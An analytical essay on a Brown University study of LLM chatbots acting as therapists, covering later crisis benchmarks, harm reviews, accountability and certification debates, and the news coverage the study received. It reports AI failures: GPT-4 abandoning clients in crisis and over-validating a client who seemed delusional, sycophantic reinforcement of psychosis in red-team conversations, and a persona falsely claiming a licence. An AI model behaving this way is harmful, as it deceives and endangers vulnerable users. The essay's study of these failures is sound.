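In the Brown study, people with relevant training saw these kinds of failure, some of them repeatedly, across several models and many versions of the prompts. That is a weaker finding than the university's announcement that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards. The study doesn't give the share of sessions in which a failure occurs. The closest thing to a count is in the 2024 version of the companion paper, which reports that GPT-4 abruptly ended two of the 27 rebuilt sessions and, in another, seriously over-validated a client who seemed to have lost touch with reality. These figures don't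 give a rate for ordinary use, because the 27 sessions come from people who agreed to publish their conversations, and someone in a severe crisis might not agree to that.

No patients took part in the study, so it could not show that anyone was harmed. P1's statement that a reply "could result in more harm" was a professional prediction.

The researchers list several limits to their study. They studied models steered with prompts, not models fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of good counseling. All the sessions came from one platform that specializes in CBT. The three psychologists lived in the same country and applied its ethics code. Iftikhar and colleagues call for future work with patients and with practitioners from other traditions.

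Single sessions also don't show how users change over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a journal viewpoint on chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with one clear tipping point. If that is right, a transcript of an hour or two could look acceptable even when the series of conversations it belongs to is dangerous.

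### The missing score for the humans

Unlike the 2025 paper, the 2024 version of the companion paper compares the model's performance with a human's, using the same 27 sessions. Two psychologists read two versions of each session, one with the human peer counselor and one with GPT-4, without being told which was which. They scored both on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which has 11 items worth up to six points each. Researchers often treat 40 out of 66 as the threshold for competence.

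| Average total score | Human peer counselors | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist 1 | 42.1 | 33.9 |
| Psychologist 2 | 28.8 | 42.1 |

One psychologist found the human counselors competent and GPT-4 not, and the other found the opposite. They practiced CBT in the same office, so a difference in training doesn't easily explain their disagreement. The first valued the human counselors' warmth and personal stories. The second thought those stories were off-topic and unprofessional, and preferred GPT-4 in 74% of the pairs and the human in 4%.

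The human counselors were also less consistent. Some of their sessions scored above 55 and others below 25, while GPT-4's scored between 30 and 50 except when it refused to continue. GPT-4 sent about half as many messages, each about twice as long, so the total number of words was nearly the same. When the psychologists complained of lectures, they were objecting to the length of individual messages.

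The version of the companion paper published in October 2026 omits these scores. Iftikhar and colleagues explain that rebuilt sessions can't capture the dynamics of a live conversation, and they leave that analysis to future studies. The reason is fair, but it also weakens the 2025 paper's findings on poor collaboration, which rest partly on the same rebuilt sessions. The blinding was also imperfect. In a comment on a GPT-4 session, one reviewer called the lack of empathy one of the biggest giveaways that a counselor is an AI.

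The psychologists agreed much more about the crisis sessions, where both condemned GPT-4's abrupt endings. The findings on crisis and abandonment therefore deserve more confidence than those on lecturing or rigid technique, on which the psychologists disagreed.

### What newer models do in a crisis

All the models in the Brown study are now at least two years old, and their successors behave differently, but evidence from 2025 still looked similar to the Brown findings. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, describes a study in which Santos and colleagues tested how safely six well-known models responded to mental health crises. The models did many things right, but few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. In another 2025 study, Judd and colleagues found that an open-source model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further talk as the user gave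 more signs of suicide risk.

By autumn 2026, the best models did much better. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in conversations of up to 20 turns with simulated patients. Some patients were suicidal or harming themselves, others faced domestic violence or misused drugs, and some were at no particular risk. The researchers ran the models with various settings, including prompts that told them to act therapeutically, which makes this study the closest thing to a repeat of the Brown setup. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest on handling risk.

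The models were weakest at exploring risk, which means asking about the patient's situation and what might protect them. They averaged 79.9 on this, compared with 99.8 on clinical judgment, and the lowest score was 22.1. The Brown psychologists similarly complained that GPT-4 didn't ask deeper questions, although the best models now do this fairly well, with scores up to 93.

The Brown counselors spent well over a year improving their prompts, but the failures persisted. In K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues found that therapeutic prompts mostly helped the weaker models. Letting models reason for longer produced no improvement on average.

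These results have some weaknesses. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the patients and also graded the conversations. Its grades matched the consensus of human clinicians 94.2% of the time, so the grading seems sound. The researchers checked the realism of the patients only against real conversations with people who were not at risk, and a model that convincingly simulates everyday worry may not convincingly simulate someone planning suicide. Two of the researchers worked at Kivira Health in the UK, and one of them has since moved to OpenAI.

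Models scored lower on a harder test, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). It covered 25 models and 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages. The clinicians also set criteria for each conversation, such as naming a particular crisis service, and weighted them by importance. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. The clinicians' own reference replies met 98.7%, but a language model had drafted those from the criteria before the clinicians revised them, so a clinician working without the criteria or a draft would probably score lower.

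The median results for each kind of behavior show where the newer models fall short:

| Behavior | Criteria met by the median model |
|---|---|
| Not moralizing | 98.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% |
| Showing compassion | 85.2% |
| Recognizing the crisis | 82.5% |
| Pointing to suitable help | 70.3% |
| De-escalating | 46.0% |
| Giving a safety disclaimer | 8.3% |

Even when a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one of the specified steps for getting help in 35.3% of conversations. Only 5.5% of those conversations never mentioned any route to human help. Flat refusals with no number to call, like the one GPT-4 gave, therefore seem to have become uncommon. A more typical failure in 2026 is a kind, sensible reply that leaves out something a clinician would have included. This is an improvement, but it also makes failures harder for users to notice.

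Neither benchmark settles the dispute over empathy. DistressBench gives points for compassion, and K-Bench for supportive conversation. A model that earns those points by saying "I understand how painful this is" is showing what the Brown psychologists called deceptive empathy. Better models won't resolve the dispute, because the objection is to any machine saying that it understands.

### Agreeing with the user, over many turns

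Sycophancy seems to have improved less than crisis response, at least in long conversations. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which people tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, behave badly, and in 18 of them it did. Raters found sycophantic engagement in 15 conversations, emotional dependency in ten and reinforcement of psychosis in ten. Ordinary users don't try to make the model misbehave, so these conversations are little evidence of how common the problem is. But someone with a fixed false belief may put the same kind of pressure on it for just as long without meaning to.

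*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports a study of this with a wider range of simulated users. Each had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and one of six aims for the conversation. These users talked to nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta. According to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health, the 810 conversations showed that chatbots can reinforce harmful psychological patterns. The right response varies with the vulnerability, because repeated reassurance is kind to most worried people but can keep obsessive-compulsive disorder going.

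### What happens to the users

The tests described above all assess what chatbots write. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues looked for evidence of how these responses affect people. The review, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, covers 119 articles. Of these, 29 were empirical studies of chatbots as mental health support. Eighteen of the 29 tested models on invented cases or benchmarks, and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots.

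The reviewers concluded that chatbots can respond inappropriately in high-risk situations, generate harmful content and show bias, much as the Brown researchers had found. They called the causal link between such replies and users getting worse "unresearched". The one survey in this group suggested that ordinary users rarely encounter harmful content.

There is more research on emotional dependence, which the Brown practitioners feared would follow from simulated empathy. Most of it links heavy or problematic chatbot use to loneliness, depression and anxiety, without showing which comes first. In a study that followed 3,843 adolescents, mental health problems predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In a randomized trial with 981 participants, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the conditions researchers assigned made no significant difference.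 Both results point to unhappy people turning to chatbots at least as much as to chatbots making people unhappy.

For their review, Diel and colleagues searched only for harms, included preprints and didn't grade the quality of the studies. They warn against concluding that the risks outweigh the benefits. John Torous, the psychiatrist among the lead authors, said at an event described in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* that researchers have neither a list of the harms chatbots cause nor methods to measure them.

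### Evidence that chatbots help

Diel and colleagues also mention early meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) that found LLM chatbots have potential as clinical tools. These findings and the reports of harm can both be right, because the pooled studies usually tested chatbots made for mental health, with safeguards and clinicians supervising, while the reported harms mostly involve people using general-purpose chatbots alone.

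Older evidence that chatbots help may not apply to LLMs at all. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, favors a definition of chatbots that covers any program designed to mimic human conversation. That includes scripted programs such as the early Woebot, which could tell a client "Oh, dear friend" only if somebody had written the line.

The most direct evidence for LLMs comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built. Heinz and colleagues published the first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group for all three conditions. A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it get no treatment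 or attention, so the trial can't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, or better than a self-help book.

The result doesn't contradict the Brown study. Therabot's developers had fine-tuned it on conversations written for that purpose, and Iftikhar and colleagues deliberately excluded fine-tuned models. Staff also reviewed messages during the trial and could contact participants if something went wrong, so the trial tested the chatbot under human supervision.

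## The accountability argument as published in October 2025

Iftikhar and colleagues make their argument about accountability in less than a page near the end of the paper. Their 18-month study gives it little support, because they observed what chatbots write, not how the law responds. For the legal side, they rely on a short account of licensing, one new statute and earlier articles by ethicists.

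Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Human therapists are professionally liable for mistreatment and malpractice.
2. LLM counselors do similar work and commit similar breaches.
3. LLM counselors fit neither existing liability models nor professional regulation.
4. Users therefore face harm that nobody has to answer for, and LLM counselors need new legal standards.

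The researchers never state the second premise in so many words, but the comparison with therapists doesn't work without it.

### Whether a chatbot does a therapist's work

The first premise is true of licensed therapists, even though boards and courts seldom act against them. To support it, the paper quotes Principle B of the APA's ethics code, under which psychologists accept responsibility for their behavior, and adds that a psychologist can lose their license for violating such principles. The example is slightly wrong because Principle B is aspirational. The code's enforceable standards on competence and avoiding harm would have supported the point correctly.

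The second premise is harder to defend, partly because the researchers insist elsewhere that a model doesn't provide therapy and that psychotherapy is more than a language task. A chatbot company could agree, and add that a profession's standards apply only to people who practice it. The APA's code binds psychologists, so when the paper reports that a chatbot violated it, this can only mean that a psychologist who sent the same reply would have violated it.

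*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* gives such a company some support. It points out that developers design assistants to provide information and solutions, and companion chatbots to act as friends, while a therapist does neither. It advises against calling character chatbots "(un)licensed therapists" because the label sets false expectations.

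The companies' marketing, however, invites a comparison with seeing a therapist, not with reading a self-help book. Grodniewicz and Hohol (2023), in *Waiting for a digital therapist*, noticed that companies had become careful not to call their products psychotherapy. Woebot's website called the chatbot a "personal mental health ally", but it also promised no appointments or waiting rooms.

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, call the resulting confusion a therapeutic misconception. The term comes from research ethics, where it describes clinical trial patients' mistaken belief that the researchers chose the treatment for their benefit. In an invented case, a patient named Jane loses her job and replaces most of her weekly sessions with a $10-a-month chatbot that her therapist recommends. It goes well until she has suicidal thoughts. The chatbot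 then offers exercises, reading and hotline numbers, and alerts the therapist, who calls her. Everything works as designed, but Jane is disappointed because she expected the chatbot to care for her as a therapist would.

The second premise is therefore strongest when a company lets users think they are getting a substitute for therapy. Character.AI's THERAPIST persona, which claimed to have a counseling license, is a clear case. The premise is much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that a user has told to act as a therapist, since the company may have contributed only by not making the chatbot refuse.

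### "No established regulatory frameworks"

In Brown University's release, Iftikhar says that "there are no established regulatory frameworks" for violations by LLM counselors. The paper makes a weaker claim, that chatbots do not fit existing liability models or professional regulation and do not have the same oversight as licensed professionals, which makes accountability uncertain. Under that description, chatbots may still have some oversight, and the companies behind them could still be found liable.

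The paper also cites an exception to the release's claim. Illinois's HB1806, which restricts AI therapy, had become law that August. Iftikhar could fairly reply that a months-old statute in one state is hardly an established framework for the country as a whole, but people in Illinois did have a rule they could cite.

The researchers' claim about liability goes further than their evidence. They write that human practitioners are professionally liable and LLM counselors currently aren't. In one sense this is trivially true, because software doesn't belong to a profession, but people harmed by a product can still sue its manufacturer. The researchers therefore also need to show that no other kind of law serves the same purpose as malpractice law, and they don't examine product liability or consumer protection law. By October 2025, families had already sued Character.AI and OpenAI. Filing those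 lawsuits didn't mean the families would win, but it showed that harmed users had somebody to sue.

A weaker version of the third premise survives: in October 2025, a harmed user had no licensing board to complain to and no settled law to sue under. Sean Ransom, the psychologist among the co-authors, put it roughly this way in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI therapy chatbots regularly commit ethical violations, Brown study finds*. Ransom said that professionals who hurt patients answer to state boards, while LLMs have no clear pathway to accountability. Jeff Huang, the computer scientist who was the study's principal investigator, thought the findings could influence regulation but also stressed how difficult such violations are to regulate. (The article describes the peer counselors as child psychologists, which makes the study sound more clinical than it was.)

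Some of that difficulty arises because regulation depends partly on how a company describes its product. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon explain that apps can avoid FDA rules by not claiming to be medical devices, and that wellness apps often fall outside HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Woebot's website said that the FDA had not evaluated the product and that it shouldn't replace clinical care, but also advertised an end to waitlists. A human therapist can't avoid a licensing board as easily, because practice acts restrict the work as well as the title. The Brown researchers cite Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon's article for their claim that LLM counselors get less scrutiny than people do. The article supports that claim for the five mental health apps it examines, but provides much less information about general-purpose chatbots.

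### Who would answer for a chatbot

"Who's responsible when things go wrong?" Ransom asked The Brown Daily Herald. There are at least four candidates, and each has a defense that is partly true:

| Candidate | What they control | Their likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, built-in safeguards | We offered a general assistant, and someone else made it a counselor |
| App company | The standing prompt, the marketing, crisis features | We bought the model and can't predict each reply |
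| Persona creator | The character's name, instructions and claimed credentials | I wrote fiction, and the platform published it |
| User | The messages, and sometimes the whole prompt | I'm the one who got hurt |

Who might be held accountable depends on the failure. If a reply to someone in crisis contains no hotline number, the developer or the app company could have added one automatically. If a persona falsely claims to be licensed, its creator wrote the claim, but the platform could have blocked it. An app company that advertises relief from depression can't easily blame the developer for what users then expect.

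The user is the least convincing candidate for accountability. Iftikhar and colleagues anticipate the reply that bad answers come from bad prompts, and reject it because it assumes that users understand both language models and therapy. One of their peer counselors could correct the model when it made mistakes, but only because of what the counselor already knew. The researchers don't choose among the other three candidates, and refer only generally to the responsibilities of developers and creators.

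### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have long debated the more basic worry that nobody may deserve blame for what a learning machine does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the usual rule that whoever controls a machine is responsible for what it does. For example, people who burn down their house while using a candle normally are responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

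Machines that learn can break this rule. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's staff did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face harms for which it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

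LLM counselors only partly fit this description. GPT-4 didn't retrain itself during a counseling session, so its developer could have tested the same model the client would use. Nobody can predict a model's replies by inspecting its internal numbers, as Matthias says of neural networks in general, but a developer can measure how often the model fails in a given kind of conversation. Matthias seems too quick to dismiss such statistics on the grounds that a low error rate doesn't rule out errors. A company that knows how often its chatbot mishandles suicidal users, and releases it anyway, has decided to accept that rate. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without advertising their dangers, which is much like what a harmed chatbot user might allege.

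Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias identified only one gap, in culpability, meaning who deserves blame. They add three more:

- Moral accountability: people can't explain their actions to one another because an opaque system shaped them.
- Public accountability: citizens can't get an explanation for what public agencies decide.
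- Active responsibility: the people who build or use a system aren't aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organizations created gaps in blame long before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to each outcome. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. It describes a chatbot built by one company, sold by another and prompted by a third party better than the elevator example does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that such gaps give people less reason to prevent harm and make victims less likely to be compensated.

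Compensation alone wouldn't close all four gaps. A chatbot company could pay the client generously and still be unable to explain why the model produced the 3:30 a.m. reply, whereas a psychologist who had sent it could tell a board what they were thinking.

Other philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist, or that they are bad. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who deny the gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who worry about them. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates one. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks some gaps are welcome. That may be right where every option wrongs somebody, but leaving out a crisis number isn't such a choice. Kiener (2025) holds that AI creates an abundance of responsibility,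 because many people are responsible for the harm it causes. Ordinary people may see it similarly. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of humans and AI agents, cites research by Noh in which laypeople spread responsibility across the humans and machines involved.

Kiener's description seems closest to the chatbot case, in which too many parties could be blamed and each can blame another. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that no solution to the moral problem has won enough agreement to settle it, but liability can be assigned by law without one. Employers already pay for employee mistakes that no employer could have predicted. An accountability gap appears only if none of the parties is held liable under the law.

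The Brown paper cites *Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy* (Sedlakova and Trachsel, 2022) for its claim that chatbots without safeguards could expose users to unmitigated harm. It doesn't cite Matthias. Sedlakova and Trachsel ask whether a conversational AI is a tool or an agent, and conclude that it can't be an equal partner in conversation and should be limited to specific functions. Ferdynus (2023) goes further in *Five reasons why a conversational artificial intelligence cannot be treated as a moral agent*, arguing that a chatbot has no consciousness, understanding, ethical reflection, practical wisdom or conscience, can't take responsibility, and should work under a therapist's supervision. These are reasons to keep a person in charge, but they don't establish which person a court could hold responsible.

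Sedlakova has since suggested, according to DIZH's *DSI Insights* (2025), that people should think of conversational AI as a fictional character and use it to complement professional therapy. Character.AI asked users to do much the same in a disclaimer, which appeared beneath a persona that claimed to have a license. The idea may help users who are calm enough to keep it in mind, but using it as a rule for deciding liability would strongly favor the platform.

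### Certification

Iftikhar and colleagues suggest that legislators could require a certificate for any AI system marketed for mental health, even a single persona. Certified systems would have to meet minimum standards of safety, transparency and data privacy. The researchers also want clinical training standards for models and their creators, but they don't say what these would contain. They list four possible features of certification.

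The first is an approval process like the FDA's 510(k), which clears a medical device if it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. That would give regulators control before anyone got hurt, and a named applicant to hold responsible after an incident. But 510(k) is an awkward model for chatbots, because a new product has to resemble an older one, and the FDA hasn't authorized any chatbot for mental health care.

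Periodic audits would help because companies keep changing their models, but it is hard to make an audit both quick and good. Ellie Pavlick, a Brown computer scientist outside the research team, pointed out in Brown University's release that the study took clinical experts more than a year, while most AI evaluation uses automatic metrics without a human involved. An audit as slow as the Brown study would mostly describe models that people had stopped using. The benchmarks of 2026 are much faster, and clinicians helped write or check some of them, so regular audits look more practical now than when the paper came out.

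Penalties for breaking the rules would give companies a reason to take the audits seriously, but the paper doesn't specify how large the penalties should be or who would pay them. The last feature, constant monitoring by a trained professional, is the most demanding.

A certificate for products "marketed for mental health" wouldn't cover general models that people prompt for therapy. The researchers tested general models with added prompts because, they say, most users who want personalized therapy from AI prompt publicly available models. The certificate could even encourage companies to drop the word "therapy" and change nothing else.

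Certification covers three of the five functions that boards and courts perform for therapists. It controls who may practice, sets a standard of conduct, and, if regulators can withdraw the certificate, gives them the power to stop a practitioner. The proposal includes no way for users to complain and no compensation for those who are harmed, which is a strange omission in an argument that starts from malpractice.

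### Certifying chatbots or forbidding them

Iftikhar and colleagues also mention, as another mechanism, laws like Illinois's HB1806, under which AI may not treat patients on its own and licensed professionals must oversee its recommendations. They present it alongside certification, as if a legislature could combine the two. But the two conflict for a chatbot that talks to clients on its own, because certification allows it to counsel people under set conditions and the Illinois model prohibits it.

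Requiring constant monitoring would bring certification closer to the Illinois model, but the chatbot would still write to the client while a professional watched. Under the Illinois model, the professional provides the therapy with help from AI. A state could sensibly combine the two only by applying them to different products, for example by certifying apps that teach relaxation exercises and banning chatbots that treat depression.

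Accountability is clearer under the Illinois model, because a licensed person is responsible for the care and is subject to existing board and malpractice law. But the model gives up chatbots' main attraction, that they can help people when no professional is available. Certification keeps that benefit, but regulators would have to build most of the accountability from scratch. The researchers don't say which approach they prefer.

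### What constant monitoring would take

The monitoring proposal requires a trained professional to oversee patients' conversations for signs of distress. Staff in the Therabot trial did something similar for a few hundred people at most. Monitoring ChatGPT would involve far more people. ChatGPT isn't marketed for mental health, so the proposal as written might not cover it, but a rule that excluded it would miss much of the actual use of chatbots for mental health.

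OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, which works out to about 1.2 million people a week. If clinicians spent ten minutes reviewing each person's conversations, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time clinicians working 40 hours each.

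This is an illustration and not a forecast. The ten minutes are an assumption, and the result changes a great deal with what the clinicians have to read:

| What clinicians review each week | People | Minutes each | Full-time clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) | 1.2 million | 10 | 5,000 |
| The same, plus signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) and emotional reliance (0.15%) | Up to 2.96 million | 10 | Up to 12,300 |
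| Every user | 800 million | 1 | 333,000 |

The last row is closest to the paper's literal recommendation, and it would require more than three times as many clinicians as the United States has licensed psychologists. The middle row counts some people more than once because one user can show several signs. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially and that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

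If we also assume that each clinician costs $100,000 a year, the smallest figure, 5,000 clinicians, would cost $500 million a year, or about 63 cents per weekly user. Finding that many clinicians would be harder than paying them. Many people turn to chatbots because there aren't enough clinicians, and these 5,000 could instead treat 125,000 people if each saw 25 clients a week.

Matthias, discussing a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available, remarks that if a human expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machines. That claim is too strong for selective review, in which one clinician covers many users. Even if suicidal conversations were ten times as common as on ChatGPT, a purpose-built chatbot with 100,000 weekly users would generate 1,500 reviews a week, enough work for about six clinicians. A company that sells mental health support could reasonably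 be required to pay for them.

Selective review depends on software flagging the right conversations. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is. It has also said that risk that becomes clear only over time is hard to recognize, because the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages. A reviewer might never have seen the conversation with the lonely client in the Brown paper, who wrote only that it was too depressing.

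The reviewers would also sometimes disagree. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. To intervene in time, reviewers would have to work nights and weekends, with about 1,200 on duty at any moment in the smallest scenario. They would then need to know whom to call. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon ask whether a chatbot should alert a therapist, the police or an ambulance crew, and find no simple answer. They add that some users would see a human stepping in as a violation of their privacy.

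OpenAI has used professionals differently. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company was starting to route conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer, was working on letting users add trusted contacts, and would have more than 90 physicians advise on mental health and help evaluate its models. The following month, OpenAI described a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, some of whom wrote model answers and rated replies. This costs far less than monitoring and may improve millions of conversations. But those clinicians advise on how the system should behave, and none of them is responsible for a particular user.

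### People who can't get a therapist

Strict rules could take chatbots away from people who have no other help. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, an interview study of people who used generative AI chatbots for mental health, many participants turned to them because therapy was too expensive or unavailable, or hadn't given them what they needed. A 28-year-old in China described living in an area without enough therapists. A 60-year-old American said a chatbot had made him more comfortable talking to a therapist, so chatbots don't always draw people away from professional care.

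People who can't get a therapist often have no realistic alternative to a chatbot, so the waiting list in the Therabot trial is close to the right comparison for them, and the trial's good results support the objection. But Therabot had special training and staff oversight, which a general-purpose chatbot with a therapy prompt lacks.

The Brown researchers, who hope that AI can lower the barriers to care, accept much of this. Huang told The Brown Daily Herald that those barriers made the research urgent. In the same article, Ransom said that chatbots can do much more good than harm, even in mental health. But Ransom described a patient using a chatbot under the direction of a well-trained CBT therapist, who could teach them to use it. That would help people who already have a therapist, but not the people the objection is about. Under the paper's proposals, those people would lose the most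 from the Illinois model and the least from certification without constant monitoring.

The objection doesn't justify leaving chatbots unregulated, though, because people with no therapist also lose the most when nobody is accountable for a bad reply. Patients like Jane have someone who notices when things go wrong. Most of the young users in RAND's survey had told no one that they were asking a chatbot for help. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon note that even a right to stop using a chatbot may mean little to someone with no other care. In *A Critical Discussion of Strategies and Ramifications of Implementing Conversational Agents*, Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) see both opportunities and risks at different levels of use in healthcare, and call regulatory frameworks an urgent need. Such rules needn't require a clinician to oversee every conversation. Honest labels, a crisis number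 that reliably appears and an office that has to read complaints would take little away from anyone who depends on a chatbot. The Brown paper doesn't propose such an office.

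## The publicity of 2026 and the OECD monitor's entries

### An October study in the March news

The Brown study made news twice. Iftikhar and colleagues published their paper in the conference proceedings on 15 October 2025, and Brown University issued a press release six days later. Psychiatric publications covered it that week. On 2 March 2026, ScienceDaily, which republishes universities' research news, ran the story, and health news services, a charity and several medical sites followed.

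HealthDay, which syndicates health stories, published *AI Therapist?* (2026) the next day, and an orthopedics practice in Atlanta carried it on its website. The story presents the study as new and cites a Brown University release of 2 March 2026. But every quotation in it also appears in the October release, so HealthDay probably took the date from ScienceDaily.

HealthDay also cautions that research presented at meetings is preliminary until a peer-reviewed journal publishes it. That caution makes sense in medicine, where a conference talk often comes long before the full paper. Computer science conferences, however, usually review and publish full papers, and this one had been out for four and a half months.

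### What the reports kept and lost

Two October reports gave session counts that appear in the paper but not in the release. Psychiatric News' *Chatbot Psychotherapists Prone to Serious Ethical Violations* (2025) reported 110 self-counseling sessions and 27 simulated ones. *AI Counselors Cross Ethical Lines*, an article for psychiatrists from the same week, also gave the total of 137.

The March stories seem to have relied on the release or on each other. They include NR Times' *Study reveals ethical risks of using AI for mental health* (2026), from a British health news site, and an article for the charity MQ Mental Health Research by Perryman (2026), in *Study Shows That AI Chatbots Aren't Ready to Be Therapists?*

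| Account | Quotes Iftikhar on accountability | Gives number of sessions | Gives model versions | Mentions simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown University, 21 October | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Psychiatric News, 23 October | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *AI Counselors Cross Ethical Lines*, October | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| HealthDay, 3 March | Yes | No | No | Only as "practice" sessions |
| NR Times, 5 March | Yes | No | No | Yes |
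| Perryman, 10 March | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Five of the six accounts kept the quotation about governing boards and malpractice. It is short, readers can understand it without knowing what a prompt is, and it could be copied directly from the release.

None of them gave the model versions. The release mentions only "various versions" of GPT, Claude and Llama, while the paper lists them, from GPT-3.0 to Llama 3.2. The peer counselors had finished their work in October 2024. Someone who read in March 2026 that ChatGPT makes a poor therapist would probably think of the version they were using then, which the study hadn't tested.

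HealthDay and Perryman also merged the two parts of the study. Peer counselors held sessions with the models that stayed private, and three psychologists reviewed the 27 simulated sessions. Both accounts say the psychologists reviewed the counselors' sessions, which makes the study sound stronger because clinicians seem to have checked all of it. The counselors' prompts were for CBT, but HealthDay says some asked for dialectical behavior therapy, a related treatment that the release mentions only in an example of what a user might type. NR Times, working with much the same material, described the design correctly.

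The worst distortion dates from October, when *AI Counselors Cross Ethical Lines* ended by quoting the researchers as warning that LLM counselors might operate "entirely outside the bounds of professional accountability." Those words are in neither the paper nor the release, and the paper only calls accountability uncertain.

Other retellings were less faithful to the paper. *AI therapy chatbots raise serious ethical concerns*, on a British diabetes site, dropped Iftikhar's name and presented the accountability argument as its own. CORDIS's *I don't need a therapist, I have ChatGPT*, from the European Commission's research news service, kept the quotation but described all ten practitioners as working at the counseling platform, where only seven did. 2 Minute Medicine's *Brown University study warns of systemic ethical risks*, from a newsletter for doctors, included no quotation or figures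 and reported that chatbots "frequently failed" to respond properly in simulated crises, although the study did not measure frequency. 2 Minute Medicine already listed this item among its recent reports in April 2026, and a copy dated 4 September still describes the study as recent.

The missing date matters most for the accountability quotation, because the law was changing. HealthDay and NR Times printed the quotation in the present tense more than four months after the release, and neither mentioned the Illinois law that the paper cites.

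### How the OECD's monitor works

The two rounds of publicity also left two entries in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor is an online database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The process described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automatic, and it includes no step at which a person chooses or writes an entry. It works like this:

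1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event." The monitor takes in the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, filters out events that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
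3. The same models classify every article separately from its text, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles come out as hazards, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm. It works from three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

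The OECD says its monitor records around 10 incidents or hazards a day, although the same page elsewhere gives an average of 30. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. The AI Incident Database, a separate project that relies on submissions, had 1,460 incidents at the time. The size of the gap suggests that these totals depend heavily on how each database collects cases.

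Every entry in the monitor carries a notice that its contents should not be presented as the official position of the OECD or its members. The OECD also says that it doesn't independently verify information from news outlets, and that including an incident doesn't mean endorsing it. An OpenAI model applied the "AI incident" label to news coverage of the Brown study, so the label is not an OECD finding about the study itself.

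### What counts as an incident

Unlike the entries, the definitions were written by people, after more than a year of discussion with national delegates and outside experts. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and an AI hazard as one in which it "could plausibly lead to" such harm.

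Both definitions cover the same four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health, which includes psychological harm
- disruption of critical infrastructure
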